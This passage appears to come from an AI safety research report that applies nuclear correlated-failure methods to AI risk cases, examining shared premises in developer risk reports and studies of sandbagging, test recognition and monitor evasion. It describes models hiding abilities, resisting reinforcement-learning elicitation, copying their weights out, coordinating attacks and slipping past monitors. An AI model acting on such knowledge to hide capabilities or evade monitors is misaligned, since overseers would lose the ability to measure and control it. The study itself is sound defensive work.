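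In practice, the correction may hardly change the total for a whole plant. In *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, calculated how much of the total can come from pairs of correlated failures before ignoring the correction causes an error of 10%. At an error factor of 3, the limit is 18%, because the correction increases the contribution from these pairs by 56%. At an error factor of 10, the limit is about 2%. In several reactor models that EPRI surveyed, the correction raised the frequency of core damage by less than 10%, but it can be significant for particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing at once.

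Engineers still apply it to accidents of that kind. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodology for ISLOCA Initiating Event Frequency Evaluation*, studied two valves in series that keep high-pressure reactor coolant out of low-pressure pipes. They included correction multipliers for the paired failures. But in the design with gate valves outside the containment building, an external leak at the first valve could cause the accident alone and accounted for more than 94% of the accident frequency, so correcting the pairs could not have changed the total much.

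AI developers can't assume that their totals are equally insensitive. A reactor model contains many combinations of failures, most of which may share no data, whereas a safety case may bound the risk from a threat by arguing that two or three safeguards would all have to fail. The product of those failure probabilities then accounts for the entire risk from that threat.

Ignoring correlation early in an analysis can also remove the affected scenarios from later calculations. Reactor analysts keep their models manageable by discarding combinations of failures below some cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues warn that a combination can fall below the cutoff only because the analyst ignored the correlation, and that nobody then corrects the estimate because the combination is no longer in the model. A developer could make the same mistake with a scenario in which three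 safeguards fail. If each has a 3% chance of failing, treating them as independent gives 0.0027%, which looks small enough to leave out of a risk budget, but the figure is 3% if one assumption underlies all three.

### When one event disables several parts

The valves in the NRC example fail separately and are linked only by the engineers' uncertainty about their failure rates. A common-cause failure, such as the same faulty maintenance on two pumps, links parts even if the engineers know every failure rate exactly.

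The simplest way to calculate it is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the total probability that one part fails, and let beta be the fraction of Q that comes from causes which disable all the parts together. For two parts,

probability that both fail = beta × Q + ((1 − beta) × Q)².

With two channels that each fail with probability 0.001 and a beta of 0.1, the common-cause term is 0.0001 and the independent term is 0.0000008. The total is about 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if the channels failed independently. Almost all of it comes from the common cause, so making the separate failures rarer would barely help. Halving beta would nearly halve the total.

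A beta of 0.1 is a round number for illustration, and measured values can be much lower. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model based on counts of failure events. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1% of failure events disable both pumps, which corresponds to a beta of roughly 0.01 to 0.02, depending on how operators schedule their tests. Even with a beta of 0.01, the two channels fail together with probability 0.000011, eleven times the probability if they failed independently.

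How often a pump failure disables both pumps also depends on its cause. About 3.5% of failures caused by the environment, such as debris or extreme temperatures, disable both, compared with 1.5% of those caused by design errors. These estimates use records from American reactors for 2006 to 2020. Common-cause events are becoming rarer. Ma and colleagues count 164 from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they expect the lack of data to make future estimates harder.

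They also discuss digital control systems, in which redundant channels may run software that does the same job. Two identical programs given the same input will usually make the same mistake, so a beta taken from pumps would be far too low for them. Two AI monitors built on the same model may be closer to this case than to the pumps.

A calculation may need both corrections. Drouin and colleagues stress that accounting for one does not account for the other, because the two can cover different groups of parts. A common-cause group might contain the pumps of one cooling system, while a state-of-knowledge group contains every pump of that type in the plant. For the two AI safeguards, a new jailbreak that gets past both the filter and the monitor is a common cause. Uncertainty about how often such jailbreaks appear is a gap in knowledge that would remain even after the developer included the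 jailbreak in the risk model.

### Earthquakes and redundant equipment

An earthquake shakes every part of a reactor at once, so it tests redundancy severely. *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* (Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues, 2017, NUREG/CR-7237), a study for the NRC, reviewed how analysts handle this. Most assume that identical equipment in the same place fails together ("one fails, all fail") and that everything else fails independently. These conventions go back to rules of thumb by the engineer Michael Bohn, which included intermediate correlations of 0.5 and 0.75, but later analysts almost always used only zero and one.

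In this setting, failures are called independent if they are independent at a given strength of shaking. In one example, a component has a 16% chance of failing when the ground acceleration peaks at 0.85 times gravity, so three such components all fail with a probability of 0.4%. At 2.5 times gravity, one component fails with a probability of 95.5% and all three with 87%. Spare equipment therefore helps a great deal in moderate shaking but very little in extreme shaking. Averaging over all possible earthquakes already accounts for the dependence that the shaking causes.

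Further dependence comes from whatever else the components share, such as the same anchor bolts or the same response to a particular frequency. Budnitz and colleagues compared the two conventional extremes with a method that separates the common sources of variation from the independent ones:

| Event | Independent, given the shaking | Partly dependent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of three identical, adjacent components fail | 1.02 per million years | 1.15 per million years | 4.16 per million years |
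| At least one of a set of components fails | 7.79 per million years | 6.49 per million years | 4.34 per million years |

The second row follows the same pattern as the chance of at least one AI catastrophe, which fell when four threats shared an assumption.

For the first row, full dependence raises the frequency about fourfold. In another example, it raises the frequency by a factor of 3.4 for two components, 6.1 for three and 8.8 for four. The effect on a plant's total seismic risk is smaller. Across ten existing risk assessments, the choice of assumption typically changed the frequency of core damage from earthquakes by 30% to 60%, and never by as much as a factor of two. Some individual accident sequences changed by a factor of two to four. Where a single failure dominated the risk, the choice made little difference.

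Budnitz and colleagues had hoped to determine the degree of dependence from data, but concluded that the data were inadequate. Laboratories have tested a great deal of equipment on shake tables, but mostly to show that it survives the level of shaking it was designed for, and often one item at a time. Real earthquakes have damaged too few identical machines standing side by side, and investigators often could not establish exactly how those had failed. The Reactor Safety Study used an older shortcut, the geometric mean of the independent and fully dependent figures. For the two AI safeguards that would be √(0.09% × 3%) = 0.52%, but the formula does not account for how the safeguards fail. The method that Budnitz and colleagues recommend also relies on judgement, because an engineer who knows the plant has to decide which sources of variation are shared.

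They suggest that the ideal experiment would put identical items side by side on one table and shake them until they failed. AI developers can run a similar test much more cheaply. By trying the same attacks on the filter and the monitor and counting how many get past both, developers can measure the joint miss rate directly instead of multiplying two separate rates. The measurement covers only attacks the testers thought to try, so it cannot show whether both safeguards would miss a disguise nobody has invented yet.

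## Which assumptions do published AI safety arguments share?

In the running example, one elicitation method supports all four bounds. Real safety arguments can come close to this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses four catastrophic threats, and all four assessments rely at least partly on the assumption that capability tests revealed what the models can do. The report does not list the assumptions that the four assessments share, so readers must infer them from the arguments.

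### How to find shared premises

To find shared assumptions, it helps to start with one threat argument and ask what has to be true for its conclusion to hold. Developers state some of these premises as assumptions or limitations. Others are easy to miss because one chapter relies on a result from another, or because a test score means little unless the testers tried hard enough. One way to check a premise is to suppose that it is false and see whether the conclusion still follows.

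Once this is done for every threat, the next step is to merge any premises that a single discovery could show to be false. For example, the premise in a biology chapter might be that testers removed the model's refusals before measuring its knowledge, while the premise in a cyber chapter might be that better software tools would not raise the score much. Both are claims that elicitation was adequate.

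A table with a row for each premise and a column for each threat can show which assumptions are shared. These are the premises with marks in two or more columns.

### An early template

The *Safety case template for frontier AI* makes its assumptions easy to identify, because it attaches a side-claim to each inference stating what that inference requires. To conclude from a low test score that a model can't help with cyberattacks, a developer has to claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model's capabilities. The template splits this into two claims: the testers made enough effort, and the model did not deliberately underperform (sandbagging). It also assumes, without offering evidence, that elicitation can't fall short in any other way.

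If fine-tuning a model on worked examples barely raises its score, the testers probably hadn't missed much and the model probably wasn't hiding anything. Both inferences fail if the examples were poor. For example, a government might have a private database of software flaws that would teach the model far more.

The template develops only the cyber argument and leaves placeholders for biological weapons and loss of control. An inability argument for biological weapons would need the same two claims about elicitation. Whether a model sandbags also depends on its motives, which belong in the loss-of-control case, so the cyber case relies on a premise from that case. This seemed a minor issue in 2024, since the template describes models of the time as very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

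At the top level, the developer has to claim that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together. The template suggests supporting this claim with third-party assessments and standard hazard analyses, but it does not suggest checking whether the separate cases share premises.

### Four threats in one report

Anthropic's February report covers all the company's models but concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable at the time. It assesses four threats. Anthropic rates the risk as very low "but not negligible" for sabotage by the model and for known chemical and biological weapons, very low for automated research, and low with substantial uncertainty for novel chemical and biological weapons. It concludes overall that the risk from each threat is low, but it gives no probabilities and does not add the risks together.

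Anthropic makes different kinds of arguments for different risks. For automated research and novel weapons, it argues that the model is not capable enough. It can't rule out that its stronger models would help with known weapons, so there it relies on classifiers that block dangerous requests, vetting of users exempted from those classifiers, and security against theft of the model weights. The sabotage argument combines four claims: training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, an alignment assessment found none, the model could not have hidden them, and it is too poor at planning in secret to get past the safeguards.

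In the table below, "central" means that the argument would lose its main support if the premise were false. "Partial" means that it would lose one line of evidence or fail for some models or scenarios. These marks are this report's judgements, not the developer's.

| Premise | Cyber misuse (2024 template) | Sabotage | Automated research | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
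| Elicitation was adequate | central | central | central | partial | central |
| The model did not sandbag | central | central | partial | partial | central |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | – | central | – | – | – |
| Its written reasoning is informative | – | central | – | – | – |
| Training did not reward concealment | – | central | – | – | – |
| New models resemble earlier ones | partial | central | partial | – | – |
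| The weights stay secure | – | partial | – | central | partial |
| A survey of 16 staff is reliable | – | partial | central | – | – |
| Claude models judge other Claude models fairly | – | central | – | partial | partial |

The last four columns all come from one company, and another developer's arguments could share different premises.

The argument about known weapons depends least on elicitation, because the classifiers would still protect Opus 4.6 if the tests had underestimated its abilities. But Anthropic also uses tests to decide which models need those classifiers. In one trial, people planning a biological weapon with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times, and Sonnet 4 has only the basic ones. If better elicitation would have raised the 1.7 to 2.8, the low rating would be wrong for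 that model.

Three premises are marked only in the sabotage column, but they indirectly affect the biology case too. Anthropic tests biological knowledge on variants of its models trained to refuse less often, and its main worry about these variants is sandbagging. It considers sandbagging very unlikely, but mostly for reasons given in the sabotage chapter, and finds it difficult to test for directly in many domains. If the alignment assessment missed hidden motives, Anthropic would therefore also have less reason to trust the biology scores. Anthropic could not explain why Opus 4.6's scores on two tests of weapons-related knowledge fell modestly during training, though it does not attribute the drop to sandbagging.

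This link may be fairly weak. Anthropic points out that a model intending sabotage has a clearer motive to hide its aims than a model skilled at virology has to hide its skill. The link is probably even weaker for automated research, because Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to do well on the kinds of mathematics and programming tasks in the tests.

### Premises that support other premises

Some rows of the table depend on others. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to count as evidence about the new one. It uses this continuity argument in three places. First, Opus 4.5 was poor at subtle scheming, so Opus 4.6 is probably not good enough at it to defeat every test. Second, earlier models behaved in deployment much as they had in testing, so Opus 4.6 probably will too. Third, Opus 4.5 has behaved well in real use, so it probably did not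 tamper with the evaluations it graded, though the main reason for trusting the graders is dozens of hours of human checking. If Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 more than Anthropic thought, the arguments in several rows would weaken together.

The sabotage and weapons arguments both assume that the model's weights are secure, but these assumptions should be merged only in part because the threats differ. The sabotage argument covers the model copying its own weights to an outside server, while the weapons arguments cover theft by outsiders. Limits on outgoing data hinder both, so a flaw in those limits would weaken both arguments, whereas hardware login keys mainly stop outsiders. The novel-weapons argument also depends slightly on weight security, because Anthropic removed some dangerous material from the training data and a thief with the weights might restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning.

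These arguments are also linked because one threat can trigger another, which the premise table does not show. For example, a model that copied itself to a poorly defended server would give thieves another place to steal it from.

Anthropic does discuss shared premises within the sabotage chapter. It describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code, and calls four bodies of evidence "load-bearing for most risk pathways": expectations formed before training, the alignment findings, the safeguards and the capability findings. A table lists thirteen claims the argument needs, each with a discovery that would cast doubt on it, such as a model scoring above 60% on a test of covert sabotage.

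Anthropic also rates the factors that reduce the risk from each pathway. Monitoring and the model's likely lack of harmful motives appear for all eight pathways. Limited capability appears much less often, because Anthropic lists it only where it directly stops the model. Usually it matters indirectly, as the reason for trusting a simple monitor or an alignment test. A premise table based only on these ratings would therefore omit limited capability, one of the most widely shared premises.

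### One survey, two threats

The staff survey matters because the tests meant to rule out automated research could no longer do so for Opus 4.6. The model scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold beyond which Anthropic could no longer rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on asking 16 technical staff whether better tools could let the model replace such a researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so.

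METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the automated-research chapter in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and the answer options were too coarse. METR had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

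The coarse options seriously limit the survey's use for estimating risk. It asked whether the replacement was more than 50% likely, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have answered "no". Sixteen "no" answers could mean a very low probability or one just under 50%. The sample was also small. If 17% of all technical staff would have answered "yes", a random sample of 16 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

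METR reviewed only this chapter, but its criticism of the survey also weakens Anthropic's argument about sabotage. Anthropic cites the same survey as evidence that Opus 4.6 struggles with long, ambiguous projects, which is part of its argument that fairly modest safeguards are enough to stop sabotage. The criticism weakens this argument less, because it also relies on tests of how well the model reasons without writing its reasoning down. METR's point about partial automation applies only to automated research.

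METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. This included METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of such reports is useful because it does not depend on one team's elicitation. It is also some evidence that the model can't carry out long projects alone, so it restores some support for the sabotage argument.

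### Two estimates for six pathways

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released to only a few customers. The assessment covers harm from the model's own misaligned actions, so all six pathways fall under sabotage in the running example. In these pathways, the model could deliberately do poor safety research, tamper with selected experiments, plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself to an outside server, or run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company.

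For any of the six pathways to cause harm, the model has to attempt it and succeed. Anthropic assesses these two conditions separately, then applies both assessments to each pathway. It has moderate confidence that the model would not attempt any of the six, and it expects monitoring to reveal most serious attempts. It puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Because the pathways share these two answers, a change in one answer affects several pathways. In February, Anthropic rated lack of motive as a strong protection against poor safety research and poisoned data, and as a moderate one against an unmonitored copy. For Mythos Preview, it lowered the first two ratings to moderate and the third to weak. The new model was better at acting covertly, and it sometimes took reckless measures to get around obstacles in its tasks. The motive ratings for the other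 three pathways stayed the same.

Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it lists one of them, the evaluations of covert capability, under both estimates. In one such test, SHADE-Arena, the model has to finish a hidden side task while a monitor watches it do an ordinary one. Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in about 3.8% of the runs with long written reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Most of the other premises serve both estimates too:

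| Premise | Would the model attempt harm? | Would an attempt succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show the limits of its covert ability | Hidden aims would have come out in the alignment assessment | Monitors would notice the attempt |
| Its written reasoning is informative | Auditors search it for hidden aims | Monitors search it for harmful plans |
| Training did not reward concealment | Otherwise aims could be missing from the reasoning | Otherwise plans could be missing from it |
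| It behaves in tests as it does in use | Otherwise good behaviour in tests means little | Otherwise the scores for covert ability may be too low |
| It resembles earlier models | Those showed no dangerous goals | With those, monitoring had a fair chance of exposing deliberately poor work |
| Claude models judge it fairly | They grade the alignment tests | They monitor its use inside the company |
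| Its weights stay secure | Not needed | Needed to stop it copying itself out |

Two of these premises were already weaker than in February. Anthropic gave less weight to the model's resemblance to earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than those between previous releases. A technical error had also exposed the model's reasoning to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of training episodes.

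The two estimates are factors in a product, so doubt about a premise they share raises the expected risk, as it did for the filter and the monitor. Suppose that if the covert-ability tests are right, the chance of an attempt is 1% and the chance that it succeeds is 5%. If they are wrong, the figures are 10% and 60%. With a 5% chance that they are wrong, the risk is

0.95 × 1% × 5% + 0.05 × 10% × 60% = 0.348%,

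about three times the 0.11% that comes from multiplying the two averages. The inputs are invented, and Anthropic does not multiply numbers in this way. But anyone who combines "unlikely to try" with "unlikely to succeed" as two separate reassurances makes the same mistake informally.

One experiment suggests that the two estimates don't always fail together. Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this model, but the monitoring system caught its harmful behaviour. However, Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal its behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were better at hiding than the tests indicate, in which case both estimates would be wrong.

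### What Anthropic says about dependence

In its April assessment, Anthropic acknowledges the most important overlap but doesn't work out how it affects the combined risk. It gives three reasons to doubt the covert-ability tests and applies those reasons to both estimates. The tests don't closely match the real pathways. They put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a hidden goal would be. And without fine-tuning on these tasks, Anthropic can't rule out sandbagging.

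Elsewhere it claims independence on weaker grounds. It cites "several independent lines of evidence" in favor of its training process, one of which is that no training environment rewarded the pursuit of power. An early version of Mythos Preview scored the environments for that check, and staff reviewed every environment it scored above 5 out of 100, plus the few it failed to score. A model with harmful aims could have kept a dangerous environment out of the review by giving it a low score, so this evidence partly depends on the conclusion it is meant to support.

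Anthropic also uses an independence assumption to argue that a model which attacked once would probably attack again and give the monitors another chance. If there are n good opportunities and the model takes each with probability p, independently of the rest, then

P(exactly one attack) = n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1).

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it approaches 37% for large n. Even a model that chose this ideal rate would therefore have about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. The argument holds even if p is unknown, because an average over possible values of p can't exceed the maximum. It could fail if copies of the model coordinated, for example by agreeing that only one would act.

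A second attack makes detection more likely only if the monitor doesn't miss it for the same reason as the first. When a METR researcher tried to get past the monitors, the monitors caught about 0% of the attacks that used the best strategy. A model that found this strategy could use it repeatedly. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find it, because the model doesn't know about the weakness and can't practise against the monitor.

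Anthropic states its clearest condition when it says that models which rarely misbehave can help supervise other models, provided their failures are independent. Opus 4.6 monitors Mythos Preview, but the error that exposed reasoning to the reward code affected the training of both. Anthropic's continuity argument works best if the two models are alike, but the more alike they are, the more likely the monitor is to share the flaws it is supposed to catch.

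## How often does capability elicitation fall short, and for several threats at once?

Elicitation falls short often enough that a low test score alone is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that letting the same models work for longer raised average scores by about 12 percentage points on two of five tests and hardly changed them on the other three. Other researchers have trained models to hide abilities, and leading models can usually tell a test from ordinary use.

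No published study appears to have measured how often testers underestimate the same model in biology, cyber and AI research at once. The evidence on joint failure is indirect, but it suggests that real elicitation methods lie somewhere between the running example, where one failure invalidates all four bounds, and the case where each bound fails separately.

### From a failed test to an inability

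An inability argument infers that a model cannot do a task because it failed a test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if it would perform well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the missing skill. A test measures only what the model exhibits, so a model that passes without cheating has the capability, but one that fails may still have it if there is a better prompt that nobody has found.

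Safety tests have to account for attackers who do more than write prompts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the goal of elicitation as the score a model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting or computing time as a motivated bad actor would use. It adds that testers can always improve a model's performance a little further, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough.

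A low score can understate a model's capability if the testers' prompts or tools were too weak, if the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), or if it recognised the test and behaved differently than it would in real use. These causes can overlap, since a model that sandbags only in tests must recognise when it is being tested. Saturated tests, such as the AI research tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, are a separate problem because their scores are too high to support an inability argument.

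### Weak prompting and tools

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They set much higher limits on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and allowed up to 999 answers per task. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right.

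| Test | Subject | Gain from a higher token limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

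The two columns overlap, so their gains cannot be added together. The increases in the third column are also unequal. The new limit was nearly eighty times the usual one for Humanity's Last Exam, but not quite double for SWE-Bench Pro, because testers already allow long runs. The small gain in software engineering may therefore mean that the usual limit is already generous. A generous usual limit cannot explain the result in medicine, where the limit rose more than six-hundredfold.

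More submissions helped on every test, so allowing only one attempt weakens testing in all five subjects. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and an attacker gets the full benefit only if they can recognise the correct one. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, especially in medicine. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, whereas someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks. The same shortfall in testing could therefore hide more cyber risk than biological risk.

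None of the five tests measures skill at misuse, but the institute also had data from two cyber tests. One was a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. All ten models in that test were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even these long runs gave only a lower bound on what the models could do.

Gains can differ within a single field too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents and found that a larger budget raised scores on an offensive test but did not meaningfully improve them on a defensive one. The offensive agents used the extra money to explore further and recover from mistakes, while the defensive agents often spent it on more searches after they had missed the crucial clue.

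The shortfall may also grow from one model to the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller token budgets, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. Newer models also solved more tasks than older ones on all six tests that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed in this way. A developer who keeps the same token limit from release to release could therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last, in several subjects at once.

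So a tight budget that one team sets for every test can lower the biology, cyber and research scores at once, but the size of the error in one subject is a poor guide to its size in another. McFadyen and colleagues report average gains for each test, not whether the models that gained most on one test also gained most on the others. Their data could give a rough answer, but with only six models, a correlation between two tests would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

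### Deliberate underperformance

Studying hidden abilities requires models whose true abilities are known, so in 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough. Training in one subject usually recovered hidden ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. But training in a subject with no hidden ability recovered little of what was hidden in the others.

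In the UK institute's auditing games, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to find out which ones were sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two models, Cedar and Oak, were. The red team gave two of the other three odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to attract suspicion.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It also said that only Cedar should be deployed, although Cedar was underperforming on many of the tests.

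In the next phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. This time it caught Cedar, but it cleared Oak, which hid its ability only on a hacking test. The team had no time to train Oak on a hacking example, so it used reasoning and coding examples, saw no improvement in hacking, and took this as evidence that Oak was not hiding any ability. Analysis after the game found that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

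That gain would have revealed that Oak was sandbagging, but it overstates by how much, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning probably also improved Oak's ability at the task. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider it easier to remove sandbagging than to prove that it occurred. Removing it may be enough for a capability bound, because the developer needs to know how dangerous the model can be, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

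One form of fine-tuning failed in two of the fields that matter for a risk budget. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide ability in biosecurity or in AI research and development, then tried to recover it with reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model's own successful attempts, so it has little to reinforce if the model never makes a good one. The most thoroughly trained models resisted in both fields. Supervised fine-tuning, which supplies good examples, worked in both. On the biology questions, ten training steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. On the coding test that stood in for AI research, recovery took about 100 steps.

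A developer relying only on reinforcement learning could therefore underestimate a model in both fields for the same reason. But each of these models had learned to hide only one ability, so Jang and colleagues could not test whether training in biology would also recover a hidden ability in AI research. The closest evidence is that fine-tuning on the biology questions restored performance on a separate virology test.

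### When recovery spreads to other subjects

| Study | Where the model hid ability | Training examples came from | Did hidden ability return elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Several general subjects | One of those subjects | Usually |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Several general subjects | A subject with nothing hidden | Very little |
| Taylor and colleagues, Cedar | Many tests | Science questions | Yes, hacking rose 17 points |
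| Taylor and colleagues, Oak | Hacking only | Reasoning or coding | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Biology | Biology questions | Yes, on a virology test |

In these experiments, recovery carried over between subjects in which the model was hiding ability, but hardly at all from subjects in which it was not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also reports successful transfer, with a different technique, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. On password-locked models, a correction fitted to one dataset recovered hidden ability on another with no loss.

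Sandbagging that makes several bounds wrong together may therefore be easier to undo than narrow sandbagging, because good examples in one affected subject can help in the others. It can also spread widely. Cedar underperformed on many of the game's tests, although the red team had not trained it on any of them. Narrow sandbagging makes only one bound wrong, but testers have to look for it in the right subject.

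A developer may prefer to fine-tune on harmless chemistry or programming to avoid teaching a model anything about weapons. If the model hides only its dangerous skills, the results for Oak suggest that harmless examples might recover none of them. Examples from one dangerous field might help with another, but none of these experiments tested biology examples on a model that was also hiding cyber skills.

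All the hiding in these experiments was artificial. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same base model. Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to hide anything. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they found that information themselves. This does not show that they could carry out such a strategy against determined testers.

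### Recognising a test

Leading models recognise tests in many subjects. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors.

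The models recognised tests at high rates across the categories, although some tasks looked more real than others. One leading model almost always judged that certain software and office tasks had a practical purpose, but when asked where the same tasks came from, it usually said a benchmark. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores are probably an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not measure whether recognition changed the models' behaviour.

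Format may explain why models recognise tests across subjects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models whose weights anyone can download. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714. The best score fell to 0.622 on a set of prompts by Devbunova (2026), in which some real requests are written like benchmark questions and some test questions are written casually. Some models that had done well fell to about chance, because they had been labelling almost anything in benchmark format as a test. A developer who uses similar multiple-choice questions for biology and cyber therefore gives a model the same clue in both that it is being tested.

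Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to prompts saying that they were part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost every model tested. The direction of this effect is worrying for a sabotage argument, because the model behaves better when it knows that someone is checking.

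Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Any reminder that the answer matters may therefore make models more cautious, so these results don't show that models behave more safely in tests than in deployment.

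Both experiments measured willingness or bias, not ability. For the three misuse and research threats, recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model also has some reason to do badly. A model could recognise every test and still perform at its best, or even use the knowledge to cheat and score too high. Recognition may therefore affect the bounds much more selectively than its presence across all four threats suggests. It bears most directly on the sabotage argument, which depends on how a model chooses to behave.

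Developers cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity and written answers of six open models. The internal signal separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Models may often recognise tests without saying so, or the signal may reflect something other than awareness, such as the style of the prompt.

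Some models do often mention that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was aware of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes experiments to detect when the model recognises a test without saying so, and others that suppress this recognition inside the model. Researchers can use suppression to see whether good behaviour depends on recognising the test, which they cannot determine from a transcript alone.

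### Trials with human experts

A reasonable objection to the running example is that developers do not rely on automated tests alone. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had experts probe the model's biological knowledge, and ran trials of how much the model helped people with virology protocols and a catastrophic biology scenario. For AI research, it used a staff survey and outside testing as well as set tasks. The cyber evidence included work on a real web browser, Firefox. If an automated biology test used a bad prompt or too few tokens, that mistake would not carry over to tests in which a person can rephrase a question, follow up on a vague answer and notice when the model is close to the right one.

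Human trials have weaknesses too, but many of them are specific to one field. A virology trial might recruit people with too little laboratory experience or give them too little time, and neither mistake would affect a cyber test. When expert trials and automated tests agree, the bound for that threat is therefore less exposed to a fault in the shared testing software, and several bounds are less likely to fail together.

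The objection is much weaker against sandbagging. A model that hides what it knows about viruses from an automated test could hide it from a scientist too. Trial participants may also use the same specially prepared version of the model as the automated tests, so a fault in that version would affect both. Trials with people take weeks and cost a lot, so they are hard to repeat whenever someone finds a better tool or prompt. An improvement found after the trials could make the biology and cyber results out of date at the same time.

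### How to measure joint failure

A direct study would test the same models in biology, cyber and AI research, first with the developer's ordinary methods and then with a much stronger effort. The stronger effort would include longer runs, better tools and supervised fine-tuning in each field, preferably by separate teams. The researchers would count a miss whenever a model crossed a danger threshold only under the stronger effort. They could then compare how often the same model had misses in two fields with how often that would happen by chance.

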